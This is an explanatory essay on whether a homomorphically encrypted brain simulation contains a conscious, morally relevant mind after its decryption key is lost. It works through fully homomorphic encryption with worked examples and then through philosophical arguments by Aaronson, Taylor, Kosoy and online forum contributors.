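# Can a homomorphically encrypted simulation contain moral patients when the key is unavailable?

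## What is a homomorphically encrypted simulation, and what is lost with the key?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data while the data stay encrypted. For example, a hospital can send encrypted medical records to a company whose computers calculate a risk score without decrypting anything. The score is also encrypted, so only the hospital, which has the secret key, can read it. In principle, the technique works for any computation. If a computer could simulate a human brain, it could also run the simulation in encrypted form, and anyone inspecting the machine would see only what look like random numbers. Suppose the owner then loses the key, but the machine keeps running. Does the simulation contain somebody whose pleasure and suffering matter, even though nobody outside can feasibly find out how they are doing, or whether anyone is there?

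A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, as a dog's do on most views. A *simulated mind* is the mind, if there is one, that results when a computer reproduces the workings of a brain or some other thinking system closely enough. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind would exist. *Functionalism*, the view most favourable to simulated minds, holds that having a mind depends on the organisation of a system's states (which states cause which, and how they connect inputs to outputs) and not on the system's material, so silicon may do as well as neurons. An *encrypted simulation* is a simulation of one or more minds that a machine carries out entirely on homomorphically encrypted data. It is much less clear whether such a machine has the organisation that functionalism requires than it is for an ordinary simulation, and the answer depends partly on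 how the encryption works.

### Computing on data without reading them

Cryptographers call the data before encryption the *plaintext*, and the same data in encrypted form the *ciphertext*. With most kinds of encryption a ciphertext is good for storing and sending and nothing else: alter it, and it decrypts to rubbish. A homomorphic scheme has an additional procedure, Eval (short for "evaluate"), which takes a function f and a ciphertext and produces a new ciphertext. It obeys the rule

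Dec(Eval(f, Enc(m))) = f(m).

If you encrypt the plaintext m, have a machine apply Eval for the function f to the ciphertext, and decrypt the output, you get f(m), just as if the machine had computed f on the plaintext. The machine itself decrypts nothing. If this holds for every f, the scheme is *fully* homomorphic. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos raised the possibility in 1978, shortly after the invention of RSA, whose ciphertexts you can usefully multiply but not add. The cryptographer Craig Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009) described the first plausible way to do both without limit.

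Under the rule, decrypting and computing can be done in either order, but Gentry points out in *Computing on the edge of chaos* (2014) that the same is not true of encrypting and computing. Computing f(m) and then encrypting it gives a ciphertext for f(m), but usually not the one that Eval produces. A secure scheme needs a great many possible ciphertexts for each plaintext, chosen at random, because otherwise anyone could encrypt a guess and see whether it matched. A single state of a simulated mind therefore corresponds to an astronomical number of different machine states.

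### A scheme small enough to check by hand

The simplest scheme known comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, pick a number q and a small number r at random and compute

c = pq + 2r + m.

Decrypting c means dividing it by p, taking the remainder nearest zero (which may be negative), and checking whether that remainder is even or odd. The remainder is 2r + m, as long as |2r + m| is less than p/2. Since 2r is even, an odd remainder means m was 1. Cryptographers call the remainder the *noise* of the ciphertext.

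Let p = 101. With q = 7 and r = 2, the bit 1 becomes 707 + 4 + 1 = 712. With q = 5 and r = 3, the bit 0 becomes 505 + 6 + 0 = 511. A machine that has these two numbers but not p can do the following.

| Ciphertext | Remainder modulo 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 511 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 712 + 511 = 1,223 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 712 × 511 = 363,832 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
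| 363,832 × 712 = 259,048,384 | 49 | 1 | **0** |

Adding the ciphertexts added the noises, 5 + 6 = 11, and the parity of a sum is the *exclusive or* of the two bits (1 when exactly one of them is 1). Multiplying the ciphertexts multiplied the noises, 5 × 6 = 30, plus some multiple of 101, which doesn't affect the remainder on division by 101. The parity of a product is the *and* of the two bits (1 only when both are 1). Adding a plain 1 to a ciphertext flips its bit, which gives *not*. Any computation a digital computer can do breaks down into these steps, so a machine that could keep doing them could do any such computation.

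These operations cannot continue indefinitely, as the last row of the table shows. The third multiplicand brings the noise to 30 × 5 = 150. Because this exceeds 101, dividing by 101 leaves 49, which is odd, and the owner of the key reads a 1 where there should be a 0. A bigger p only delays this error. For a security level of 128, Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* suggests a p of 16,384 binary digits and up to 128 digits of noise in each fresh ciphertext. One could then multiply about 127 fresh ciphertexts together before the bits became unreliable, far fewer than a brain simulation would need.

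### Bootstrapping, and a key locked inside its own box

Anyone who has p can reduce the noise from 30 to 6 by decrypting 363,832 to the bit 0 and encrypting that 0 afresh as 511. Multiplying by 712 then gives a remainder of 30 and the right answer. But the machine does not have p. Sending every noisy ciphertext to the owner for refreshing would defeat the purpose of the scheme, and it would also stop the simulation once the owner lost the key.

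Gentry's solution of 2009 has the name *bootstrapping*. Decryption is itself a computation. It takes a key and a ciphertext as inputs and gives a bit as output, and a homomorphic scheme can run computations on encrypted inputs. So the owner gives the machine an encrypted copy of the secret key, sk, and the machine runs the decryption procedure *homomorphically* on the worn ciphertext c:

c′ = Eval(Dec, Enc(sk), Enc(c)).

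By the rule above, c′ is an encryption of what the decryption procedure would output, which is m. During the process, m is under two layers of encryption, and the homomorphic decryption removes the inner layer along with the old noise. Running the decryption procedure adds new noise, but always about the same amount, however noisy c was, as long as c still decrypted correctly. If this leaves room for at least one more operation, the machine can alternate operations and refreshes indefinitely.

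Gentry compares the trick to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes with defective gloves that stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, the worker pushes the whole box into a fresh one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks it there, and keeps working. The plain integer scheme narrowly fails the test because dividing by p takes more multiplications than the noise allows. The fix is to publish a hint, which is a long list of numbers containing a small secret subset that adds up to about 1/p. Most of the division can then happen before the refresh begins. Security now depends on nobody being able to find either the subset or p directly.

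There are therefore three keys. The *secret key* decrypts ciphertexts, and "the key" on its own always means this one. The *public key* is published so that anyone can encrypt new data under the scheme, but it can't decrypt. In the integer scheme, it is a long list of encryptions of zero, and one encrypts a bit by adding it to the sum of a random selection from the list. The *evaluation key*, also published, is what the machine needs to keep computing. It usually consists of the secret key, or numbers derived from it, in encrypted form. (Many papers count it as part of the public key.) Losing the secret key removes only the ability to decrypt. The machine still has everything it needs to run, usually including an encrypted form of the secret key itself.

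Gentry knows of no attack that exploits publishing a key encrypted under itself for most schemes, including his own, but security is hard to prove, so cryptographers list it as a separate assumption called *circular security*. A chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, avoids this assumption, but someone has to choose the chain's length in advance. An encrypted simulation that uses a chain therefore has a fixed maximum lifespan, and one meant to run forever needs a key encrypted under itself.

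### The lattice schemes that people use

The integer scheme is easy to explain but impractical. Taken literally, the setting above makes q 128⁵ binary digits long, so a single encrypted bit would fill more than four gigabytes. Schemes in practical use rely on a problem called *learning with errors*, whose difficulty comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces of very many dimensions.

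In this problem, somebody picks a secret list of n numbers, s, and publishes a large number of equations of the form b = a·s + e, where a is a public random list, e is a small random error, and all the arithmetic wraps around at some large number. Without the errors, anybody could recover s from about n equations by the elimination method taught in school for simultaneous equations. But the errors grow with each round of elimination until the result is unusable. The security assumption is that no efficient method can recover s, or even distinguish the published equations from a table of random numbers.

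One scheme of this family, by Gentry, Sahai and Waters, has a particularly neat form, which Gentry sets out in his survey. The ciphertext is a square table of numbers, a matrix C, and the secret key is a vector v for which

C·v = m·v + (a small error).

Multiplying v by the ciphertext just scales v by the message, nearly. Multiply two ciphertexts together and the product scales v by the product of the messages:

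C₁·C₂·v = m₁m₂·v + (m₂e₁ + C₁e₂).

The bracketed term at the end is the new noise. This scheme therefore works like the toy scheme, except that the ciphertext is a matrix and a vector takes the place of p. Bootstrapping deals with the noise as before.

*How To Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* (Mui, 2025) describes a version closer to what engineers run, using polynomials with up to 65,536 coefficients. The secret key is a polynomial s with small coefficients. To encrypt a number m, the owner picks a random polynomial C₁ and publishes it along with C₂ = s·C₁ + 1,000,000·m + error, where coefficients wrap around at 10³⁰⁰. Anyone who knows s can decrypt by subtracting s·C₁ from C₂ and dividing by a million. Each multiplication uses up six of the 300 digits, so after fifty multiplications in a row a bootstrap has to restore them. The evaluation key includes an encryption of s² and encryptions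 of s with its coefficients shuffled. The results are approximate, as in any computer model of a physical system that rounds its numbers.

### One time step, over and over

Turning this into an encrypted simulation takes surprisingly little. Let s₀ be the starting state of the simulated brain: a very long string of bits that records, say, the voltage of every patch of cell membrane and the strength of every synapse, together with whatever surroundings the simulated person has. Let f be a *circuit*, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, that computes the state one time step later. An ordinary simulation computes s₁ = f(s₀), then s₂ = f(s₁), and so on. The encrypted one starts from c₀ = Enc(s₀) and computes

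c₁ = Eval(f, c₀), c₂ = Eval(f, c₁), c₃ = Eval(f, c₂), …

By the rule, c₁ decrypts to f(s₀), which is s₁. In the same way, c₂ decrypts to s₂, and so on for as long as the machine runs. This is possible because bootstrapping keeps the noise down and because, by the definition of a fully homomorphic scheme, the ciphertexts do not get longer as the computation proceeds.

A circuit has no loops and cannot take a different route for different data. Gentry explains that this is necessary because a running time that depended on the encrypted contents would reveal something about them. An ordinary program could skip the parts of a simulated brain where nothing is happening, or stop when the simulated person died. An encrypted simulation does the same amount of computation whether the person is in dreamless sleep or in agony, and it continues after the person dies until someone outside stops it.

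### What an outsider sees

An *outsider* is an agent who can access the machine but does not have the secret key. The outsider can see the circuit f, its number of gates, the number of ciphertexts (which puts an upper limit on the size of the simulated brain's state), the number of steps so far and the time each step takes. If f is a brain simulator from a published textbook, the outsider can recognise it.

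The simulated state itself is hidden from an outsider without the key. Cryptographers require these schemes to have *semantic security*, which is defined by a game. In a version about minds, the outsider chooses two brain states of the same length, one of a person in severe pain and one of that person asleep, and someone else tosses a coin to decide which to encrypt. The scheme is secure if no efficient method lets the outsider guess which was encrypted with a probability more than negligibly above one half. So the outsider can know both possible states in complete detail and still be unable to tell which one the machine is computing.

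Watching the simulation run does not help an outsider learn what it contains. Eval is public and uses no secrets, so an outsider in the game can run the simulation forward from the encrypted starting state and inspect every ciphertext it produces. If a feasible analysis of those ciphertexts revealed the contents, the outsider could win the game, and the scheme would not be secure. Semantic security also makes it infeasible to tell whether two ciphertexts encrypt the same thing. Gentry gives the example of a company that stores encrypted files and sends three back to the owner on request, but cannot tell which of its stored files match the ones it sent. Similarly, an outsider comparing ciphertexts from different times in the simulation cannot tell whether the simulated person's state is changing or stuck.

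Gentry notes that the owner can encrypt the program as well as the data, because a program is itself data that an interpreter, such as Turing's universal machine, can run. The computer then runs a universal circuit on both. An observer without the key can see only that circuit and an upper limit on the size of the encrypted program and data, so they can't tell whether the computer is simulating a person, simulating a thunderstorm or multiplying zeros.

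The simulation's outputs are also unreadable without the key, because Eval always produces ciphertexts. A related technique, program obfuscation, aims to hide a program's workings while leaving its outputs readable, so a mind inside an obfuscated program could in principle answer questions. A mind in an encrypted simulation could not communicate with anyone who lacks the key. Outsiders can still encrypt new inputs with the public key, which gives them some ability to alter the simulation without seeing what happens inside it.

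### Fixed by the published data, and infeasible to find

It is tempting to think that without the key the ciphertexts no longer have any definite content. For a properly made public-key scheme this is wrong. Suppose that one ciphertext were a valid encryption of both 0 and 1 under the same public key. Decryption gives a single answer, so it would be mistaken in one of the two cases, and the scheme would break its guarantee of decrypting correctly. The public key and the ciphertext together therefore leave room for only one plaintext. The same goes for every later state of the simulation, because the machine derives it from the first by a public procedure. (A lone ciphertext with no public data beside it settles much less: with 93 in place of 101, the number 712 decrypts to 0, and such wrong keys become important when the question is how many minds the machine holds.)

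An outsider with unlimited computing power could read the mind by trying possible secret keys until one fit the published public key, then using it to decrypt. Each check is quick, but there are far too many keys to try. At a security level of 128, a common choice, the best known attacks take around 2¹²⁸ steps, and a computer that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. The contents are therefore *computationally infeasible* to find, which means that finding them is possible in principle but takes more steps than any physical computer could carry out.

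Nobody has proved that breaking the encryption without the key is infeasible. A guess at the key is easy to check, so a proof that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) might break this kind of cryptography along with most others. Gentry says that cryptographers do not know whether strong cryptography is possible. The evidence they have is indirect. An efficient method for typical cases of learning with errors would also yield an efficient method (a quantum one, for some settings) for the *hardest* cases of certain lattice problems, and the best known algorithms for those take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Quantum computers do not seem to do significantly better. Kun, who works on homomorphic encryption and writes about it for a general technical audience, adds that many clever people have looked for attacks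 and found none, which is true of all cryptographic assumptions, but that the problems behind homomorphic encryption are newer than most.

The security proof for an early lattice scheme by Regev reveals an exception to the claim that the published data fix the plaintext. The proof replaces the real public key with a table of random numbers of the same size. Encrypting with this table destroys the message, because the resulting ciphertext is, to within a negligible difference, random and independent of the message. Even unlimited computing power could not recover it. Yet under the learning-with-errors assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the fake key from a real one. So an outsider who finds a running machine, and did not see anyone make its keys, has no feasible way to confirm from the numbers alone that the ciphertexts have contents.

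### Four ways for a key to be unavailable

People who discuss the loss of the key often run together situations that differ in who could still read the simulation.

- **Hidden.** Somebody has the key and keeps it from the outsider. That person can look in on the simulated mind at any time, and might be persuaded or forced to hand the key over.
- **Out of reach.** The key exists as a physical record, but the outsider cannot get to it. It might be aboard a spacecraft that left the solar system long ago. There may or may not be anyone with the record who could use it if the ciphertexts ever caught up.
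- **Erased.** Someone once had the key, and every readable copy is gone. The number has not ceased to be the one that fits the public key, and the evaluation key still contains it in encrypted form, but no agent anywhere can use it.
- **Never held.** No agent ever had the key. A sealed device might generate all three keys, print the public and evaluation keys, and overwrite the secret one before anybody could copy it.

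The distinctions between these cases are not entirely sharp. Mui mentions schemes in which decryption works only if enough people agree to it and contribute their shares of the key. No single person need ever have held the whole key, but these people can still decrypt as long as the shares survive, so the case is closer to a hidden key than to a key that nobody ever held. A key that nobody ever held also differs from the case of the sham public key, where there is no decryption key at all.

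Someone observing only the machine could not tell the four cases apart. The circuit is the same, the ciphertexts can be identical, and the steps take the same time. The difference between a hidden key and an erased one lies elsewhere in the world or in the past.

### How far off is a brain-scale case?

Computing on encrypted data is still far slower than computing on decrypted data, though the gap has shrunk a good deal. The first implementation of Gentry's scheme took about half an hour to compute a single logic gate, according to ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners. In 2014 Gentry put the overhead of then-current schemes at "at least in the high millions". By early 2026, Slashdot reported, encrypted computation on ordinary processors and graphics chips was usually estimated to be thousands to tens of thousands of times slower than the same work on decrypted data. Intel had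 just demonstrated a dedicated chip, Heracles, which The Stack describes as about 5,000 times faster at encrypted computation than Intel's best general-purpose processors. That figure is Intel's own and compares two ways of doing encrypted work, so it does not mean that the slowdown has gone.

Kun describes the state of the art in 2025 as face recognition in a few seconds on one powerful graphics processor, and guesses that encrypted language models will not be practical until 2030 or 2035. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) already presents a system for running a language model with eight billion parameters on encrypted prompts. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, and nobody has yet simulated one faithfully, even without encryption.

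Suppose someone had built a brain simulation that ran in real time without encryption. With a slowdown of ten thousand, the encrypted version would need nearly three hours for each simulated second and twenty-seven years for a simulated day. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because most neurons are silent at any given moment, and an efficient plaintext simulation would skip them, which an encrypted circuit cannot do. Mui's timings for an optimised system, 2.6 milliseconds for 16,384 multiplications and 15 milliseconds for a bootstrap, allow a rough check. If a brain simulation needed 10¹⁵ multiplications per simulated second (an assumption, since nobody knows the true number), one such system would take about five years to simulate each second, not counting bootstrapping.

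## If a simulated mind is conscious, can encryption or the loss of the key change that?

The best-known version of this question comes from Andy Drucker, then a student of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson considers what would happen if we "homomorphically encrypted a simulation of your brain" and then "hid the only copy of the decryption key, let's say in another galaxy." Anyone in our own galaxy would see a computer turning gibberish into more gibberish. Aaronson asks whether the computer would nevertheless "be silently producing your consciousness."

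In a comment on a later post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* (2022), Aaronson makes the condition more precise by requiring that no resident of this galaxy can feasibly distinguish the program's state at any moment from random bits. Drucker's key is out of reach but still exists.

Aaronson's talk puts the case next to some older ones. Suppose everybody on earth simulates one of your neurons by passing pieces of paper around, and takes years over a single second of your thought. Or suppose that nothing computes your responses at all, because a lookup table larger than the observable universe already lists what your brain would do after every possible sequence of stimuli. Many scientists find it obvious that a "sufficiently-accurate" simulation of a conscious person would also be conscious. Aaronson thinks this stays obvious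 only as long as nobody asks which of these arrangements are sufficiently accurate. (He himself explores a theory on which consciousness also takes irreversible physical processes, so that the right computation isn't enough.)

### From torture to random bytes

An online puzzle about brain emulation poses the problem in ethical terms, through five cases, each slightly different from the one before. The victim is a man called John Smith.

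| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| Torture | Somebody grabs John Smith off the street, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his body and mind to exactly their earlier condition |
| Simulated torture | A computer simulates the scanned brain through ten seconds of torture, over and over |
| Replay | The computer has stored every state of that simulation on disk, and now loads the states into memory in order, each overwriting the last |
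| Replay with a lost key | The same, but the stored states are in encrypted form under an ordinary cipher, and the key is gone |
| Replay under a one-time pad | The same, but with a one-time pad as the cipher |

The puzzle's author is sure that the torture is wrong even though it leaves no trace, and equally sure that the replay under a one-time pad is harmless, because the computer only writes random bytes to memory. Somewhere between these two cases in the table, what the computer does must change from wrong to harmless, but no two neighbouring cases look different enough to explain the change.

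A *one-time pad* is a random key as long as the data. Each bit of the pad determines whether to flip the corresponding bit of the data. Any ciphertext can be decrypted to any plaintext of the same length with the right pad, so the same bytes can decrypt to John Smith in agony with one pad and John Smith on a beach with another. Without the pad, the ciphertext carries no information about him.

The ordinary cipher is different because its key is short. At one byte for each of about 120 trillion synapses, a single brain state takes up 120 terabytes, and ten seconds at one state per millisecond takes 1.2 exabytes. Decrypting a stored state with every possible 256-bit key gives at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings, out of roughly 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible strings of that length, so the chance that some wrong key yields another working brain is negligible. The recording with the lost key therefore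 has exactly one sensible content, a man under torture. The recording under a one-time pad has no content of its own, though no feasible test can distinguish the two.

Most people who replied to the puzzle thought that if anyone suffered, he suffered when the computer first computed the states, and that replaying them by copying them from disk to memory doesn't hurt him again. The person who posed the puzzle pointed out an awkward consequence of this view. A computer could toss a coin at each step to decide whether to compute the next state or read it from disk. The states in memory and the outputs would be the same either way. If only the computed steps count, then moral weight depends on an implementation detail that doesn't affect anything the computer produces.

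### Computing a state and loading one

The two kinds of step differ, though, in what would happen if the state were changed. Suppose one bit of the simulated state records that a nerve in John Smith's hand is firing. If you flip that bit at step 500 of the live simulation, the computer calculates step 501 from the altered state, and everything that follows is what his brain would have done without the signal. If you flip it in the replay, only step 500 changes, because step 501 is read from the disk.

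By this distinction, a homomorphically encrypted run is live. Adding a plain 1 to the right ciphertext flips the hidden bit, and the machine computes the next ciphertexts from the altered one, so they decrypt to a brain in which the nerve did not fire. In the replay with a lost key, changing a stored ciphertext only garbles one frame. Drucker's case therefore belongs with the second case in the table rather than the fourth, although to an outsider both machines output random-looking numbers. One of the people who had dismissed the replay made the same exception, admitting that he would be uncertain about a torture simulation running live under homomorphic encryption.

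It is unclear why something that did not happen should affect what somebody feels. An ordinary program contains code for situations that never arise. Deleting the unused code leaves the steps of the run unchanged, but the program loses some of its ability to respond to other inputs. If that ability matters to experience, you have changed the experience by removing code that did nothing. If you keep deleting unused code, you end up with a program that can do only this one run, which is a recording.

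This objection is slightly weaker against encrypted circuits than against ordinary programs, because every gate operates at every step, leaving no idle code to delete. You could still replace the gates, one at a time, with devices that output a prerecorded value, which would raise the same puzzle. But the puzzle also arises for the unencrypted simulation, so anyone who accepts that John Smith suffers there already does so despite the puzzle.

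### The premise about digital minds

Jessica Taylor, in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), turns Drucker's question into an explicit argument. She starts with a conscious digital computer, encrypts it with the key close by, carries the key away and finally destroys it, and claims that none of these changes removes the consciousness. She concludes that an encrypted mind with no key anywhere is probably conscious. (What she goes on to infer about physics is a separate matter.)

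Her argument depends on its starting point, for which she gives three brief reasons. One is that if no digital computer could reproduce a brain's behaviour, physics would have to include *hypercomputation* (processes that no ordinary computer can imitate), and there is little reason to believe it does. This supports the claim that a computer could behave like a brain, but a critic of digital minds can accept that and still deny that the computer would feel anything.

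Her next reason, the philosopher David Chalmers's *fading qualia* argument, does address feeling. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. In the argument, a brain is converted into a simulation bit by bit while its behaviour stays the same. If the final simulation feels nothing, then experience either vanished at one tiny replacement or faded gradually while the patient kept insisting that colours were as bright as ever. Both are hard to believe, although an opponent can still accept one of them.

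Finally, Taylor points out that if we knew digital computers could not be conscious, we would know that we are not living in a computer simulation. She thinks it presumptuous to claim to know this based on a theory of mind. That is a good reason not to be certain that digital minds are impossible, but someone can accept it and still think them unlikely.

She also assumes *supervenience*, the principle that two things can't differ mentally without differing physically. Someone who believes that only living tissue can feel, or that souls attach to some machines and not others, will reject the argument at this point. In their view, encryption makes no difference because the computer never contained a conscious mind.

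### Encrypting with the key at hand

Computers already run programs through layers of other programs. A *virtual machine*, for instance, is a program that imitates a whole computer, on which other programs can run as if on real hardware. Hardly anyone who believes in digital minds thinks a mind would disappear if you moved it onto a virtual machine. Taylor argues that encryption with the key nearby is another such layer, since whoever has the key can decrypt the simulation whenever they like.

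Taylor's example is a company that employs brain emulations as office staff. It encrypts the workers and decrypts only their finished work, so that it gets the work without anyone experiencing doing it. Taylor doubts this would work. The workers might be writing papers about consciousness, and encryption wouldn't change what they wrote. Her principle is that you can't get something from nothing, so if the results are those of a conscious process, and nobody removed the part responsible for consciousness while leaving the behaviour intact, then consciousness presumably occurred along the way.

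This principle is too broad on its own. Aaronson's lookup table would also give the right results, and many people who believe in digital minds are reluctant to accept that a table could be conscious. How the machine arrives at the results is what matters, so the argument has to rest mostly on the virtualisation claim.

It can carry a good deal. When the machine runs a brain simulator in encrypted form, each bit of the simulated state has its own ciphertext, and each gate of the simulator has its own block of operations on ciphertexts. If the state of one neuron affects another in the plain simulation, the ciphertexts for the first affect the ciphertexts for the second in the encrypted one. The pattern of influence is still there, and an outsider with a copy of the circuit can trace it. Encryption hides which value each part has. That is a much smaller change than replacing the whole pattern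 with a table. (If the owner encrypts the program as well, the correspondence is less direct, as it is for any program that runs through an interpreter.)

Even if nobody feels anything during the encrypted run, the experience is unlikely to occur when the owner decrypts the result, because decryption involves so little computation. In the integer scheme, it takes one division and a check of the remainder. If an emulated worker thinks for a year and answers a question with a yes or a no, the owner performs one such division, and a year of experience can hardly fit into it. The owner could also decrypt every intermediate state, as Taylor allows, but each decryption uses only its own ciphertext. The owner could do them in reverse order or all at once, and no decrypted state would help to produce the next. Decrypting the history is therefore a form of replay, and someone who thinks nobody suffers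 when John Smith's stored states pass through memory has no reason to think that somebody suffers here.

A subtler proposal is that experience requires both the encrypted run and a later decryption. Suppose the simulation runs on Monday and the owner decrypts the files on Friday. Then either the worker felt something on Monday because the decryption was going to happen, or the feelings from Monday's run occurred on Friday. Neither option is contradictory, but I doubt that anyone would propose either except to avoid Taylor's conclusion.

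Chalmers's argument also adapts to encryption. We start with an unencrypted simulation of a brain and encrypt one neuron. A device at the neuron's boundary holds the key, encrypts incoming signals and decrypts outgoing ones. We then encrypt a neighbouring neuron, remove the devices between the two, and continue through the brain, slowing the unencrypted part so that the encrypted part can keep up. At the end, the only devices left are at the eyes, ears and muscles. The simulated person talks normally throughout. Anyone who accepts the original argument for digital minds but denies that the encrypted brain feels anything has to explain why experience could fade as neurons are encrypted but not as they are replaced with digital ones.

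Taylor calls the position that accepts digital minds but denies that encrypted ones are conscious "picky quasi-functionalism". Its defenders have to say that the company's scheme works, and that the staff stop having experiences when somebody switches the encryption on but keep writing the same papers about their experiences. They also need a principle that allows for conscious minds on virtual machines but not under encryption. The most promising candidates restrict which readings of a machine's states count, for example by ruling out any reading that nobody could feasibly find. But the reading is easy to find when the key is next to the machine, so a principle of that sort excludes encrypted minds only once the key is gone.

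### Carrying the key away

Taylor next imagines moving the key away from the machine one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. She stops there so that somebody could still fetch it. She argues that if no single centimetre makes a difference to the simulated mind, then moving the key the whole distance doesn't either.

This argument has the form of a *sorites*, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. A light-year is nearly a billion billion centimetres, so small differences could add up. An opponent could say that experience fades as the key recedes, just as a heap shrinks. Taylor replies that the fading would not affect anything the simulated person did or said. That makes the fading odd, but the form of the argument is still flawed.

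She has a better argument that doesn't rely on small steps. Suppose the company keeps the key a light-year away for the whole run, then brings it back to decrypt the results. The results are the same as they would have been with the key in a desk drawer. If the run would be conscious with the key in the drawer but not with the key far away, then the company could, after all, get the work of a conscious mind without the consciousness, just by sending the key away.

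The machine runs on the evaluation key and never uses the secret key. Until somebody uses the secret key, it affects the simulation no more than any other nearby object does. The view that the key's distance doesn't matter therefore needs very little defence. Anyone who thinks distance does matter has to accept either that the mind stops being conscious when the key reaches some exact distance, or that its consciousness fades gradually without any change in what the simulated person says or does.

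### Destroying the key

Now somebody burns the distant key. Taylor asks whether your consciousness could depend directly on an event a light-year away that you cannot observe. If it did, and the change in your consciousness affected your behaviour, people could use you to send signals faster than light. If your behaviour stayed the same, you would go on talking about your experiences while having none, like philosophical *zombies*, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to conscious people but feel nothing.

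Relativity makes this position harder to defend. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If the key burns one light-year from the machine, every moment in a period of almost two years of the machine's history is simultaneous with the fire for some possible observer. If the simulation runs ten thousand times slower than real time, that period covers nearly two hours of the simulated person's life. If the experience stops when the key burns, nothing in physics determines when in those two hours it stops. Aaronson raises the same difficulty about a person who agrees to die once a copy of them is running on Mars, and asks in whose frame of reference the copy has to come first. The experience could instead stop a year later, when light from the fire reaches the machine, but the machine has no sensors pointed at the fire and would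 run the same way if a lead wall blocked the light.

Taylor assumes that consciousness is local, meaning that a distant event can't change whether a machine is conscious unless some signal from it reaches the machine. Anyone who rejects her conclusion about the burnt key has to deny this. They must hold that two machines could be physically identical, in identical surroundings, with a sufferer in one and nobody in the other, because of a difference a light-year away. They could compare being conscious to being a widower, since a man becomes a widower when his wife dies, however far away she is and before any news reaches him. But widowhood is a fact about his relation to somebody else, and he feels no different until he hears, which suggests that experience, unlike widowhood, is local.

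Taylor also asks whether the experience would stop at the fire and resume if somebody later guessed the key. She concedes that guessing it might take an enormous search, in which case the experience would not return without real computational work. But trying one number after another is nothing like simulating a brain, and it is hard to believe that it supplies the missing experience. A lucky guess would not even need a search. Someone doodling a long row of digits might write down the secret key without knowing what it was. On the view that experience requires that a key exist, writing those digits would restore the mind's experience, and erasing them would end it.

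### The copy of the key inside the machine

Even after the key is burned, a machine that uses bootstrapping usually still has an encrypted copy of it. Someone who thinks a mind needs its key could therefore reply that the key still exists.

The copy does weaken one reason for thinking that losing the key ends the mind. One contributor to the torture puzzle suggested that an encrypted mind is partly in the data and partly in the key, so deleting either deletes the mind. This is reasonable for a one-time pad, because the pad is as long as the brain state and the data mean nothing without it. But the secret key stored in the other galaxy was only ever a means of reading John Smith's condition. At 16,384 binary digits, it is less than a ten-billionth of the size of the 120-terabyte brain state, far too small to contain much of a person, and the data published with the machine already determine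 it.

However, an outsider can't decrypt the encrypted copy of the key, so the copy won't reassure you if you think a mind must be accessible to somebody. Nor should the mind depend on the copy. A scheme can use a chain of keys instead, in which case the last key doesn't need an encrypted copy. This choice avoids the assumption of circular security, and it would be strange if it also determined whether anyone was in pain.

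The copy could matter a great deal on one theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. In a comment on Aaronson's post about black holes, Vanessa Kosoy uses the theory to argue that an encrypted person, Alice, has no experiences unless she herself knows the decryption key or has the computing power to find it. Kosoy calls the argument an informal sketch. On this theory, Alice has an experience only if the universe is running the program "Alice" on the corresponding input. The universe is running a program only if physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs, and this counterfactual is relative to Alice's own knowledge of physics and mathematics. Without the key, she cannot work out how the ciphertexts would differ if she chose differently. They look random to her either way, so her program does not count as running, and she should not expect to experience anything.

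Unlike most theories, this one implies a definite answer, but the answer has strange consequences. If the company decrypts Alice's reports and acts on them, her choices affect the world in ways she can predict, so she seems to qualify for experience after all. Losing the key would then matter, and the fire a light-year away would again affect whether she has experience.

In schemes that encrypt the key in the same format as the data, an outsider could paste the encrypted copy of the key into the part of the simulated state that represents a sheet of paper on Alice's desk, and use the public key to add a note of explanation. The outsider couldn't read the paper, but Alice could, because the digits are unencrypted inside the simulation. By Kosoy's criterion, she would start having experiences when she read the key, even though she would have said before reading it that she was looking at a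 sheet of paper.

### The ruined keys

If Taylor is right, losing the key removes only the evidence that the mind is conscious. A contributor to *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Aaronson's talk, makes this point with a story. Bob and Debra work at a company that uses encrypted minds. Bob wears the key to a mind called Alice, and Debra wears the key to one called Charlie. The two minds have the same architecture but different memories, and both are spending five minutes considering whether they are conscious. Bob and Debra take their keys out and go to the bathroom for four minutes.

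When they return, Debra plugs her key in, and a minute later Charlie answers that he is conscious and supplies a new and convincing proof. Bob's key has gotten wet, and he gets only gibberish from Alice, so he decides to shut her down. Debra objects that Alice is built like Charlie and can't have lost consciousness because of an accident in a bathroom. Bob concedes that the accident can't have ended her consciousness, but he says that Alice can no longer prove she is conscious and may never have been. For all he knows, a misplaced semicolon in her program made her output a recipe for blueberry pie.

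Then a colleague called Flora comes in with a printed proof from her own encrypted mind, Edward, whose key she has just ruined in the same way. Edward's case is better than Alice's because he did prove that he was conscious, but nobody can tell whether something has gone wrong with him since. Charlie, who has been listening, asks Debra to waterproof her key as soon as possible, because he doesn't want anyone to use a broken key as an excuse for shutting him down.

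The story assumes a proof of consciousness that would convince a sceptic, which nobody has. Its author suspected that the weak point was treating proof and consciousness as separate, but the separation looks safe here. Bob learns nothing new about Alice from the keys getting wet, so he has no reason to think her less likely to be conscious than he did five minutes earlier.

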